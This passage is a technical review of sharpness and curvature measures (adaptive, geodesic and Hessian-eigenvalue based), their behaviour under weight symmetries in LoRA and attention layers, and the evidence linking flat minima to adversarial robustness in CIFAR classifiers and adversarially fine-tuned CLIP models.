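The top eigenvalue varies by a factor of almost 16 while the robust error stays the same. Each doubling of the weights divides the eigenvalue by about four because curvature is the rise in loss relative to the square of the distance the weights move. When the weights double, a change to them must also be twice as large to have the same effect on the predictions. The same rise in loss then occurs at twice the distance, so the curvature falls to a quarter. Exact scaling would give eigenvalues of 7960 and 497.5. The small mismatch probably comes from parameters that were not rescaled, such as those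 of the final classification layer.

The two sharpness measures hardly change because their radius is relative to the norm of each layer's weights, so the permitted perturbation doubles when the weights double. The average-case values differ by up to 0.15, which is within the variation between random draws.

This remedy works only for whole layers. In a ReLU network, multiplying a single neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the predictions unchanged, but a limit based on the length of the whole layer does not adjust to this change. Elementwise adaptive sharpness does, because it works weight by weight.

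### The split inside a LoRA update

LoRA adds the product of its two trainable matrices to the frozen weight matrix. In the smallest possible case all of these are single numbers, and the effective weight is $w = w_0 + ba$. Suppose the loss is half the squared error and reaches its minimum at $ba=1$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12(w-w_0-1)^2 = \tfrac12(ba-1)^2$$

Someone who fine-tunes $w$ directly finds a curvature of 1. With LoRA the weights are $a$ and $b$, and at the minimum the Hessian is

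$$H=\begin{pmatrix} b^2 & 1\\ 1 & a^2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{with eigenvalues } 0 \text{ and } a^2+b^2$$

If $a=b=1$, the top eigenvalue is 2. If $a=10$ and $b=0.1$, it is 100.01. The effective weight $ab$ is 1 in both cases, so every prediction is the same.

The zero eigenvalue belongs to the direction in which $a$ rises and $b$ falls while their product stays at 1. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) warns against reading such flat directions as evidence of robustness or good generalisation, because moving along them does not change the network's function.

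Chopra and colleagues differentiate with respect to the trainable parameters. When they fine-tune a model with LoRA, its top eigenvalue therefore depends partly on how training happened to divide each update between the two LoRA factors.

Adaptive sharpness removes this dependence. At a small radius, its average-case version weights each diagonal entry of $H$ by the square of the corresponding weight. In the example, the weighted sum is

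$$a^2\cdot b^2 + b^2\cdot a^2 = 2(ab)^2 = 2$$

for both LoRA models. The worst-case version also agrees between the two, because multiplying every entry of $H$ by the sizes of its two weights gives a matrix of ones, whose top eigenvalue is 2.

But adaptive sharpness does not make LoRA models comparable with fully fine-tuned ones. In full fine-tuning, $w$ itself is trainable, so the weighted curvature is $w^2$, which depends on the pretrained value $w_0$. When $w_0=3$, the weighted curvature is 16 for full fine-tuning and 2 for LoRA, although the two models are identical.

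### Mixing symmetries in attention layers

In practice the LoRA factors are matrices. Write the update as $GH^\top$ (here $H$ is a weight matrix, not the Hessian), where $G$ and $H$ have $h$ columns each. For any invertible $h\times h$ matrix $A$,

$$(GA^{-1})(HA^\top)^\top = GA^{-1}AH^\top = GH^\top$$

so $A$ changes the weights but not the update. If $A$ is diagonal, it only rescales the columns. Otherwise it mixes them, and each new weight is a combination of several old ones.

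Elementwise adaptive sharpness copes with rescaled columns but not with mixed ones. Take the loss $\tfrac12\|GH^\top-T\|_F^2$, with $T$ a target matrix, at a minimum where $GH^\top=T$. The curvature for any weight in column $j$ of $G$ is the squared length of column $j$ of $H$, and the reverse also holds. The sum of curvatures weighted by squared weights is therefore

$$2\sum_{j=1}^{h}\|g_j\|^2\,\|h_j\|^2$$

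where $g_j$ and $h_j$ are the columns. Multiplying $g_j$ by 10 and dividing $h_j$ by 10 leaves the sum alone. Now let the target be the 2 by 2 identity matrix, and compare two solutions:

$$G=H=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad G=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\; H=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Both give $GH^\top = I$. The weighted sum is 4 for the first and 40 for the second, and it grows without limit as the 3 increases.

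Many CLIP image encoders are transformers, and their attention layers have the same symmetry. These layers determine how much each image patch draws on the others. If the rows of a matrix $Z$ are the patch vectors, the attention scores come from $ZW_QW_K^\top Z^\top$, so they depend on the weight matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through the product $W_QW_K^\top$.

Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain that adaptive sharpness satisfies the main invariances of vision transformers, but for attention they consider only multiplying $W_Q$ by a number and dividing $W_K$ by the same number. Another invariance they list, for GELU (a smooth relative of the ReLU), is only approximate. It requires that doubling the input doubles the output, but GELU outputs 0.84 at an input of 1 and 1.95 at an input of 2, rather than 1.68.

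In *Hide & Seek*, da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) argue that the mixing symmetries explain why earlier researchers found only weak correlations between sharpness and generalisation in transformers. Besides $W_Q$ and $W_K$, an attention layer has a second pair of matrices that affect the output only through their product. By the paper's count, the two symmetries make half of the parameter space redundant in a layer with one full-width attention head.

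The redundant share of the attention weights is much smaller with several heads, because $A$ can mix columns only within a head. It is one twenty-fourth in CLIP's ViT-B/32 image encoder, where each layer has 12 heads of 64 dimensions. But the measured sharpness can still change a great deal, as the example with two columns shows.

### Geodesic sharpness

The remedy that da Silva and colleagues propose treats all weight settings related by a symmetry as a single point. The space of these merged points is called a quotient manifold. They define worst-case sharpness on it as

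$$S_{\max} = \max_{\|\xi\|\le\rho}\; \mathcal{L}\big(\gamma_\xi(1)\big)-\mathcal{L}\big(\gamma_\xi(0)\big)$$

averaged over batches. Here $\gamma_\xi$ is a path that starts at the trained weights with initial velocity $\xi$. It is a geodesic, the equivalent of a straight line in a curved space. The velocity $\xi$ must also have no component along the directions that leave the function unchanged.

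The size of $\xi$ depends on the current weights. One of their two metrics is

$$\|\xi\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}\big((G^\top G)^{-1}\xi_G^\top\xi_G + (H^\top H)^{-1}\xi_H^\top\xi_H\big)$$

A matrix $A$ that mixes the columns of $G$ mixes those of $\xi_G$ in the same way, and the factor $(G^\top G)^{-1}$ cancels the effect. Equivalent models therefore have the same set of permitted changes.

In the LoRA example with single numbers, the metric becomes $\xi_a^2/a^2+\xi_b^2/b^2$, and the permitted directions change both numbers by the same proportion. The geodesics multiply $a$ and $b$ by the same exponential factor, so the product $ba$ changes from 1 to $e^{\sqrt2\rho}$ at the edge of the ball. At a radius of $\rho=0.1$, the geodesic sharpness is 0.0115 for both LoRA models. Adaptive worst-case sharpness is also the same for both, at 0.0107, so the new measure has no real advantage here.

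Da Silva and colleagues know of no exact formula for the geodesics of attention layers, so they approximate them by adding a curved correction to the straight path. Without the correction, and with a suitable metric, the measure reduces to adaptive sharpness. They use adaptive sharpness for transformer layers that have only the simpler symmetries. The construction also requires the columns of $G$ and $H$ to be linearly independent, which they may not be in trained weights. They therefore add a small constant to the diagonal of $G^\top G$, and report that a small enough constant does not affect the results.

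### Geodesic sharpness and generalisation on ImageNet

Da Silva and colleagues tested the measure on three groups of models. The first has 72 CLIP models, ViT-B/32 networks that Wortsman and colleagues had fine-tuned on ImageNet with random hyperparameters. Da Silva and colleagues measured the sharpness of these models on 2,048 training images, in batches of 256. The second group has 35 versions of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The third has 50 diagonal linear networks, toy models in which each coefficient is the product of two weights.

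They compared sharpness with the generalisation gap, which for CLIP is test error minus training error. They measured the correlation with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of model pairs in which the sharper model has the larger gap minus the share in which it has the smaller gap.

| Models | Adaptive worst-case sharpness | Geodesic sharpness, first metric | Geodesic sharpness, second metric |
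|---|---|---|---|
| 72 CLIP models, ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
| 35 BERT models, MNLI | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 50 diagonal networks | −0.68 | −0.83 | −0.86 |

On ImageNet, the geodesic measure gives a much stronger correlation with the generalisation gap, but in the opposite direction to what the flat-minimum argument predicts. In about 85% of the pairs of CLIP models, the sharper model has the smaller gap. For BERT, flatter models tend to have smaller gaps, but the correlation is modest. Da Silva and colleagues call the change of sign surprising and accept that it limits the measure as a predictor until someone can explain it.

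A model with a smaller gap between training and test error can still be less accurate. For example, a model with 20% training error and 26% test error has a gap of 6 points, but it is less accurate on the test set than a model with 5% training error and 24% test error, which has a gap of 19 points. The ImageNet result therefore does not show that sharper CLIP models are more accurate. It also does not cover adversarial images or images under distribution shift.

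Later theoretical work uses this idea. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) presents a proof that flatness on a quotient manifold controls how smoothly a network's output varies with its input. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) cites the argument that transformers need a quotient construction, but its own theorem for transformers assumes that the symmetries are well-behaved.

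*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) instead replaces ordinary distance with the Fisher information metric, which measures a weight change by its effect on the predicted probabilities. The paper's motivation is that weight changes which preserve the function can make the Hessian trace arbitrarily large or small, which is true of the scaling before batch normalisation but not of every symmetry. In the LoRA example, the trace $a^2+b^2$ can grow without limit but never falls below 2.

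*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) combines sharpness with the length of the weight vector because a rescaling that lowers one often raises the other. For example, doubling the weights before batch normalisation divides their curvature by four and multiplies their squared length by four. In the LoRA example, however, the trace and the squared length both equal $a^2+b^2$, so the combined measure would still depend on the split between $a$ and $b$.

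### The scale of the logits

Logits are the scores that a classifier feeds into the softmax. In CLIP, they are the scaled cosine similarities. Multiplying all the logits by a positive number $s$ leaves the highest one highest, so accuracy stays the same. But the probabilities change, and so do the cross-entropy loss and its curvature.

A two-class example with a single weight $w$ shows the effect. Let the correct logit exceed the other by $sw$, and let $p$ be the probability of the correct class. The curvature of the loss with respect to $w$ is

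$$s^2\,p(1-p)$$

At $w=2$ the curvature is 0.049 for $s=0.5$, 0.105 for $s=1$, 0.071 for $s=2$ and 0.001 for $s=5$. It rises at first because larger logits respond more strongly to the weight. It then falls because $p$ approaches 1 and the loss flattens near zero. A very confident classifier can therefore look flat even though it makes the same decisions as a less confident one.

Adaptive sharpness does not correct for this. In the example, it multiplies all four values by $w^2=4$, so their ratios stay the same. Unlike the symmetries discussed above, scaling the logits changes the loss. Andriushchenko and colleagues demonstrate the problem using a linear model that classifies all its training data correctly. As they scale up its weights, both the loss and the adaptive sharpness fall towards zero.

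Their remedy, which they take from earlier work, is to divide the logits of each image by their standard deviation across the $K$ classes:

$$\tilde f(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\sqrt{\tfrac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(f(x)_i-\bar f(x)\big)^2}}$$

where $\bar f(x)$ is the mean logit. Multiplying the logits by $s$ multiplies the numerator and the denominator equally, so the factor cancels. This makes it easier to compare models with different training losses, and Andriushchenko and colleagues compute sharpness both with and without it.

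Normalising each image's logits separately also discards information about confidence. The logits (10, 0, 0) and (0.1, 0, 0) both become about (2.12, 0, 0), although the first prediction is nearly certain and the second is close to a guess. The trained weights are also generally not at a minimum of the normalised loss, because training minimised a different loss. Worst-case sharpness on normalised logits can therefore reflect the slope of the loss as well as its curvature.

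Logit scale matters particularly when comparing robust CLIP models with ordinary ones, because adversarial training often makes a model less confident. A difference in raw curvature could therefore come partly from a difference in confidence. Measuring both models with and without normalisation would help show how much.

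## Flatness and robustness in adversarially trained image classifiers

The idea that flatness helps against adversarial attacks is older than robust CLIP models. Researchers developed it on small classifiers, mostly trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. Adversarial training replaces each training image with a version that PGD has perturbed, usually by at most 8/255. Researchers first considered flatness as a possible explanation of why this training goes wrong.

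Adversarial training can cause robust overfitting, in which the loss on attacked training images keeps falling while the loss on attacked test images starts to rise. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, trained a version of ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, for 200 passes through the data (epochs). Its accuracy on attacked test images peaked at epoch 103, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. By the end, it classified 84% of attacked training images correctly but only 43% of attacked test images. In ordinary training, the gap between training and test accuracy stays below 10 points.

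The robust loss worsens more than the robust accuracy. In a similar run by Stutz and colleagues, the robust loss on test images climbed to about 4. A classifier that gave each of the ten classes a probability of 10% would have a loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. Most of the excess came from images that the network misclassified even without an attack, but the loss also rose on images it classified correctly.

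In 2020, Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter identified robust overfitting as a central problem and proposed stopping training early. In experiments by Stutz and colleagues, early stopping lowered the robust test error (100% minus robust accuracy, here under the full AutoAttack) from 62.8% to 54.6%, so a more elaborate method is of little use unless its error is lower than 54.6%.

### Adversarial weight perturbation

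Wu and colleagues plotted the robust loss along random directions in weight space, recomputing the attack at each point. The plotted valley was wide before epoch 103 and narrowed afterwards, as the gap between training and test robustness grew. They saw the same pattern with other architectures and datasets, and designed AWP to keep the valley wide. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\nu}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta+\nu}(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big), \qquad \|\nu_\ell\|\le\gamma\|\theta_\ell\| \text{ for every layer } \ell$$

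The image perturbations $\delta_i$ differ from image to image, but all the images share one weight perturbation $\nu$. With the default settings, each training step runs as follows:

1. PGD takes ten steps against the current weights $\theta$ and produces an adversarial version of each image in the batch.
2. With these images fixed, the algorithm computes the gradient $g$ of the batch's loss with respect to the weights. It sets $\nu_\ell=\gamma\|\theta_\ell\|\,g_\ell/\|g_\ell\|$, so each layer moves uphill by a fixed fraction of its own length.
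3. It computes a second gradient, at the perturbed weights $\theta+\nu$.
4. It removes $\nu$ and applies the second gradient to the original weights $\theta$.

This adds about 8% to the training time. Searching for $\nu$ with five or ten steps instead of one made almost no difference to robustness.

A first-order expansion shows what the method penalises. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the robust loss and $r$ the length of $\nu$ (treating the network as a single layer), then

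$$\mathcal{R}(\theta+\nu)\approx\mathcal{R}(\theta)+r\,\|\nabla\mathcal{R}(\theta)\|$$

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) penalises the slope of the loss at the current weights. The gradient of that penalty is the Hessian multiplied by the uphill direction, so it depends little on curvature in other directions. This may be why Stutz and colleagues still found sharp adversarial directions in networks trained with AWP.

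Under a 20-step PGD attack, AWP with $\gamma=0.01$ raised final-epoch accuracy from 44.4% to 54.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 20.8% to 30.3% on CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes). Most of that gain comes from avoiding overfitting. When Wu and colleagues compared the best epoch of each run, the gain was 2.6 points on CIFAR-10 (with $\gamma=0.005$) and 3.5 on CIFAR-100. They also added AWP to five existing training methods on larger networks. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 0.5 to 3.1 points, while clean accuracy changed by between −1.4 and +0.7 points.

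Wu and colleagues concluded that flatness narrows the gap, but that this helps only if the network also fits the attacked training images well. Among the methods they compared, early stopping gave the flattest plot and the smallest gap, but not the highest robust accuracy on test images, because training ended when the network classified only 60% of attacked training images correctly. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.02 flattened the plot further and lowered robust accuracy on both training and test images.

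They justify AWP with a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of guarantee about networks with randomly perturbed weights. Let $R$ be the error rate on attacked training images, $R_{\text{new}}$ the rate on new ones, and $u$ a random weight change whose entries have standard deviation $\alpha\|\theta\|$. With probability at least $1-q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_u[R_{\text{new}}(\theta+u)]\le R(\theta)+\big(\mathbb{E}_u[R(\theta+u)]-R(\theta)\big)+4\sqrt{\tfrac1n\Big(\tfrac{1}{2\alpha^2}+\ln\tfrac{2n}{q}\Big)}$$

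The middle term is average-case sharpness, and the last term does not depend on the weights, so flattening the minimum lowers the bound. The paper prints $1/2\alpha$ inside the root, but the standard formula for two Gaussians with equal variance gives $1/2\alpha^2$. With the standard formula, the last term is about 42 for ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, even if $u$ is as long as the whole weight vector. Smaller perturbations make the term larger. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, the bound guarantees nothing about these networks, although it does give a reason to try flattening.

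### Sharpness compared across training methods

Wu and colleagues relied on plots. Stutz and colleagues measured sharpness in dozens of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Besides plain adversarial training and AWP, they included

- TRADES, which penalises differences between the predictions for clean and attacked images;
- MART, which gives more weight to misclassified images;
- training with extra unlabelled images, to which another model had assigned labels;
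- self-supervision, in which the network also learns to predict how far an image has been rotated;
- changes to the optimiser, batch size, activation function, labels and data augmentation.

Average-case sharpness of the robust loss was measured using random changes to the weights, up to half as long as each layer's weights, while the worst-case changes were far smaller. The test images came from the same source as the training images, and attacks in training and testing had the same limit of 8/255. The results therefore concern generalisation to new attacked images of the same kind and do not test generalisation under distribution shift.

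Robust loss correlates more strongly with average-case sharpness (Pearson correlation 0.85) than with worst-case sharpness (0.54). In a linear fit, average-case sharpness would account for 72% of the variation in robust loss, and worst-case sharpness for 29%. This raises doubts about the rationale for AWP, which targets the worst case. Stutz and colleagues point out that the worst-case measure is more sensitive to the chosen radius, which makes it harder to compare across methods.

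| Training | Robust test error | Robust training error | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness | Robust test error with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 62.8% | 10.7% | 1.21 | 6.48 | 54.6% |
| Label smoothing | 61.2% | 8.0% | 0.65 | 2.72 | 54.0% |
| Entropy-SGD | 58.6% | 46.1% | 0.28 | 1.80 | 56.9% |
| Batch size 8 instead of 128 | 58.2% | 31.4% | 1.55 | 12.27 | 58.2% |
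| AWP | 54.3% | 43.1% | 0.35 | 2.68 | 53.6% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 48.9% | 43.2% | 0.32 | 1.20 | 48.9% |

AWP and the extra images both give flatter and more robust networks than plain training. Entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to find flat minima, does not fit this pattern well. It has the lowest average-case sharpness in the paper's main comparison but only middling robustness, and with early stopping it does worse than plain training. Its training error is close to that of the network with extra images, but its error rises by 12.5 points from training to test images, compared with 5.7 for that network. The network trained with a batch size of 8 is also an exception, since it is sharper than the plain one by both measures but its robust error is 4.6 points lower.

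Some of the 0.85 correlation probably reflects the network's confidence. Sharpness and robust loss are both based on cross-entropy, and Stutz and colleagues computed both on test images, so a less confident network can score better on both without classifying many more attacked images correctly. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards probabilities below 100%, cut average-case sharpness almost by half and robust loss from 3.91 to 2.12, but it lowered robust error by only 1.6 points. Confidence does not explain everything, though, because randomly changing some training labels, which sets the same average target as label smoothing, lowered robust error to 56.2%.

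The paper also reports sharpness for eight networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. Stutz and colleagues take these as confirmation that flatness accompanies robustness, because the RobustBench networks as a group are flatter and more robust than the ones the team trained. Within the group, however, flatter networks tend to have higher robust loss. The rank correlation between robust loss and average-case sharpness, calculated from the published values, is about −0.8. The sharpest network, at 0.70, has the lowest robust loss, and the flattest, at 0.08, has the highest. The flattest network also has very low confidence in its predictions, with a clean loss of 1.84 although it misclassifies only 15% of unmodified images.

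All eight networks were trained with early stopping. Average-case sharpness may therefore be good for detecting overfitting but poor for ranking networks once early stopping has removed most of it. Eight networks with different architectures are too few to settle this.

### The top eigenvalue

Zhewei Yao and colleagues had earlier linked large Hessian eigenvalues to poor adversarial robustness in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018). According to Stutz and colleagues, Yao's team acknowledged that the eigenvalues depend on the scale of the weights.

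Stutz and colleagues found that the top eigenvalue rose along with robust overfitting during a single training run but did not correlate well with robustness across methods. Self-supervision gave the smallest eigenvalue, 389, with a robust error of 57.1%. AWP had a lower robust error, 54.3%, but a larger eigenvalue, 1200. Entropy-SGD had by far the largest eigenvalue, 5773, but still had a lower robust error than plain training, whose eigenvalue was 1990. Reducing the batch size from 128 to 8 raised the eigenvalue to 3132 but lowered the robust error.

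Their table doesn't rule out a correlation. Without the two rescaled copies of the plain network, nine networks remain, and the rank correlation between their eigenvalues and robust errors is 0.58. The Pearson correlation is only 0.24, mainly because of Entropy-SGD. With so few networks, either value could be due to chance. Yao's result could still hold among networks with similar weight scales, such as successive checkpoints of one run.

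### Noise and activation functions

Later researchers looked for other ways to flatten the minimum. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion*, added small random noise to the weights in TRADES and reported gains in both robust and clean accuracy. This is surprising at first, because Wu and colleagues had found that random weight changes did not help, whether small or large. But Jin and colleagues do more than average over the noise. They expand the network's output in powers of the weight change $u$ and penalise differences between a clean image $x$ and its attacked version $x'$ in the first-order terms

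$$\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)^\top u \quad\text{and}\quad \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x')^\top u$$

and likewise in the second-order terms. The penalty compares how the two outputs respond to a weight change, and does not directly limit the size of the response. The loss surfaces in the paper's main text are also weak evidence of flat minima, because they vary the image and not the weights.

In 2026 Yu and colleagues changed the activation function instead. One of their families is

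$$\sigma(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-\alpha z}}$$

whose second derivative peaks at $\alpha/2$. A large $\alpha$ makes the function bend sharply near zero, like a ReLU, and a small one makes it almost linear. With $\alpha=1$, the common Swish function, a ResNet-18 trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 48.1% under AutoAttack. With $\alpha=14$ it had 54.8%, compared with 51.4% for the ReLU. Robustness peaked when the maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10, for two architectures, three methods of adversarial training, and both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

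Yu and colleagues attribute the peak to flatness, because the root-mean-square diagonal entry of the Hessian was lowest in the same range. But they measured the Hessian in ordinarily trained networks, not in the robust ones. Below 4, clean accuracy also fell in those networks, so robustness may decline there because a nearly linear network can't represent the classes well. They trained only one network per setting. The best range for the activation function looks reasonably consistent, but its link to flat minima of the robust loss remains untested.

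### From weight changes to image changes

A linear classifier shows how AWP's relative weight changes compare with attacks on the image. It gets an image $x$ right when the margin $w\cdot x$ is positive, and the following changes can each lower the margin:

| Change | Largest drop in the margin |
|---|---|
| Image change of length $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon\|w\|$ |
| Weight change of fixed length $\rho$ | $\rho\|x\|$ |
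| Weight change of relative length $\gamma$ | $\gamma\|w\|\|x\|$ |

A relative weight change of size $\gamma$ does exactly as much harm as an image change of length $\gamma\|x\|$. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) usually uses $\gamma=0.005$, which is equivalent to changing the image by 0.5% of its length. An attack at 8/255 can change a uniformly mid-grey image by about 6% of its length, so in this simple case AWP adds only a little to the image attack.

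Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses the same kind of two-gradient step as AWP but on the clean loss. Its standard form fixes the length $\rho$ of the weight change. A linear classifier can then make the resulting drop in margin, $\rho\|x\|$, small relative to the margin by enlarging its weights. Larger weights don't protect against an image attack, because the attacker's effect $\epsilon\|w\|$ grows in proportion to the margin. SAM may improve robustness in deep networks for other reasons, but the linear case shows that flatness at a fixed radius does not imply robustness.

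In a deep network, the weight change $V$ that imitates a change $d$ to the input $h$ of a layer with weights $W$ is given by

$$W(h+d)=(W+V)h,\qquad V=\frac{W d\,h^\top}{\|h\|^2}$$

The relative size of $V$ is at most $\|d\|/\|h\|$. If the loss stays low under every such weight change, it must therefore also stay low under small changes to the layer's input. However, low average sharpness over a dataset does not guarantee this for each image.

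Walter and colleagues (2026) tried to turn this kind of connection into a certificate, a radius within which no perturbation can raise the loss by more than a chosen amount. They used an upper bound on the relative curvature in the last layer,

$$B=\|W\|_F^2\,\|h\|^2\,(1-\|p\|^2)$$

where $h$ is now the feature vector that enters that layer and $p$ the vector of class probabilities. The certificate bounds the rise in loss by a term proportional to $B$ and the square of the perturbation, plus a small cubic term.

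Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found an error in the derivation of the certificate. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradient averages to zero over the dataset, but the derivation takes it to be zero for every example. The counterexample has three training points, all with the input $x=1$, two in class 1 and one in class 0. The best classifier gives class 1 a probability of 2/3, at which the three gradients cancel although none of them is zero. Moving a class-1 point from 1 to 0.99 raises its loss by 0.00232, but the certificate's bound on the increase is 0.000011, more than 210 times too low.

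The missing slope matters in trained networks too. Opazo perturbed the last-layer features of 2,048 test images in each of five CIFAR-10 networks, moving them in the steepest direction. With perturbations of up to 0.3% of the feature length, the loss rose by more than the quadratic term in every case. At 1%, it did so in 98% of cases. The corrected bound restores the slope:

$$\mathcal{L}(h+d)-\mathcal{L}(h)\le\|\nabla_h\mathcal{L}\|\,\|d\|+\tfrac18 D^2\|d\|^2$$

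Here $D$ is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class changes $B$ but not $D$ or any of the predictions. The corrected bound is close to the actual rise for very small perturbations but about 38 times too high at 1%.

Even a correct bound of this kind covers only the last step of classification. Robustness to changes in the image also requires a limit on how far a change in the pixels can move the features, and the curvature of the last layer does not provide one. A network with a very flat last layer could still be easy to attack if its earlier layers turn tiny pixel changes into large feature changes.

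### Evidence closer to ImageNet

The adversarial training experiments described so far used small images, and most of the networks started from random weights. In one exception, which resembles the fine-tuning of CLIP, Wu and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned a pretrained network on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs. Adding AWP raised its robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 54.9% to 57.4%, so AWP can also help when training starts from pretrained weights. Other researchers have since developed low-rank versions of AWP for CLIP.

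There is little evidence from ImageNet. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) extends measurements of flatness beyond CIFAR to ImageNet data, but it compares ways of augmenting the training images, not methods of adversarial training. For most of its benchmarks it averages three separately trained networks, but one ImageNet experiment uses a single run. The study therefore cannot show whether the correlation of 0.85 that Stutz and colleagues found would hold in adversarially trained networks with 1,000 classes and much larger images.

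## What curvature measurements on robust CLIP models report

For adversarially fine-tuned CLIP models, the main curvature measurements come from Chopra and colleagues. They compared four versions of CLIP ViT-B/32, whose image encoder is a transformer with 12 blocks and about 88 million weights:

- a model after ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet;
- a WiSE-FT model, which averages fine-tuned and pretrained weights;
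- a TeCoA model, trained on attacked images;
- a model trained with GRACE, the paper's own method, which trains LoRA factors and perturbs the weights most in the sharpest layers.

The table below lists the top Hessian eigenvalue for each model, in the units of the paper's table, beside the accuracies from the paper's main experiments. Each eigenvalue comes from 50 steps of power iteration on the Hessian of the training loss with respect to all trainable parameters, using batches of 512 images.

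| Model | Top eigenvalue | Clean accuracy, ImageNet | Robust accuracy, ImageNet (4/255) | Mean clean accuracy, V2, Sketch and R | Mean accuracy, ImageNet-A and A-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.5 | 74.86% | 0% | 55.98% | 25.80% |
| WiSE-FT | 3.3 | 70.20% | 0% | 56.06% | 36.17% |
| TeCoA | 1.8 | 52.54% | 24.40% | 37.18% | 7.48% |
| GRACE | 1.6 | 74.21% | 25.44% | 54.41% | 22.67% |

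The two adversarially trained models, TeCoA and GRACE, have about half the top eigenvalue of the other two, and only they have any robust accuracy. Accuracy on the shifted test sets (V2, Sketch and R) follows a different pattern. TeCoA is almost as flat as GRACE but 17 points less accurate. The ordinarily fine-tuned model has more than twice GRACE's eigenvalue, but its accuracy is within 1.6 points of GRACE's.

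### Flatness and resistance to attack

The correlation between top eigenvalue and robust accuracy across the four models is −0.995, but it comes almost entirely from the gap between the two adversarially trained models and the other two. Any other property that separates adversarial training from ordinary training would correlate with robust accuracy about as well. Chance is also hard to rule out with so few models. If curvature were unrelated to robustness, GRACE would still rank flattest and TeCoA second in one of every twelve random orderings.

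Comparisons within the pairs add little. WiSE-FT is slightly flatter than ordinary fine-tuning, but both models fail completely under attack. GRACE is slightly flatter than TeCoA and has one point more robust accuracy, mainly because it classifies many more images correctly before the attack. However, only 34% of the images GRACE gets right stay correct under attack (25.44 out of 74.21), compared with 46% for the less flat TeCoA (24.40 out of 52.54).

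The difference of 0.2 between their eigenvalues may also be noise. A random batch of 512 photographs contains only about 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so another batch could give a different value. The paper's supplement describes no repeated estimates.

Theory doesn't guarantee a close match either. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, argue that flatness implies local but not global robustness. Even without the error that Opazo found in their certificate, a flat model could resist very small perturbations and still fail at 4/255.

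### Flatness and accuracy on other images

The flatter model has the higher mean accuracy on V2, Sketch and R in only two of the six possible pairs of the four models, and in one of those (WiSE-FT against ordinary fine-tuning) the margin is 0.08 points. The count for ImageNet-A and A-Plus is also two out of six.

The top eigenvalues for WiSE-FT and ordinary fine-tuning differ by only 6%, but WiSE-FT is 10 points more accurate on the natural adversarial images. The top eigenvalue therefore does not capture what WiSE-FT preserves from the pretrained model.

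TeCoA's results differ most from what the flat-minimum argument predicts, and another study also found that it does poorly on natural adversarial images. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) reports that adversarial fine-tuning cut CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-A by about 50 points with TeCoA and about 45 with FARE. The CLIP model in that study must have started with much higher accuracy than ViT-B/32, which classifies only 32.69% of ImageNet-A correctly before fine-tuning. The paper attributes the drop to overfitting, because the ImageNet images used for fine-tuning lack diversity. If that is right, TeCoA's drop in accuracy has little to do with whether its minimum is flat.

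When Chopra and colleagues repeated the accuracy tests on CLIP ViT-B/16, which divides each image into smaller patches, the order of GRACE and ordinary fine-tuning reversed. GRACE reached 63.10% on V2, Sketch and R, compared with 60.43% for ordinary fine-tuning. TeCoA was again far behind, at 47.20%. They give no eigenvalues for the fine-tuned ViT-B/16 models, so their results don't show whether curvature changed along with accuracy.

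### A missing factor of ten

The paper's table gives the eigenvalues in units of $10^4$, but its text uses $10^3$. The top eigenvalue after ordinary fine-tuning is therefore either 35,000 or 3,500. Moving the weights a distance of 0.01 in the direction of highest curvature would raise the loss by about 1.75 if the larger value is correct, or 0.175 if the smaller one is. The ratios between the four models stay the same if the error affects them all equally.

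The learning rate weakly favours $10^3$. On a loss of $\tfrac12\lambda\theta^2$, each gradient descent step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $\theta$ by $1-\eta\lambda$. The supplement lists a learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$ for GRACE. With $\lambda = 16{,}000$ the multiplier is −2.2, so the weight overshoots the minimum and ends up further away at each step. With $\lambda = 1{,}600$ it is 0.68, and the weight converges to the minimum. This calculation holds only for plain gradient descent. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the step for each weight, and the supplement's training details do not name the optimiser.

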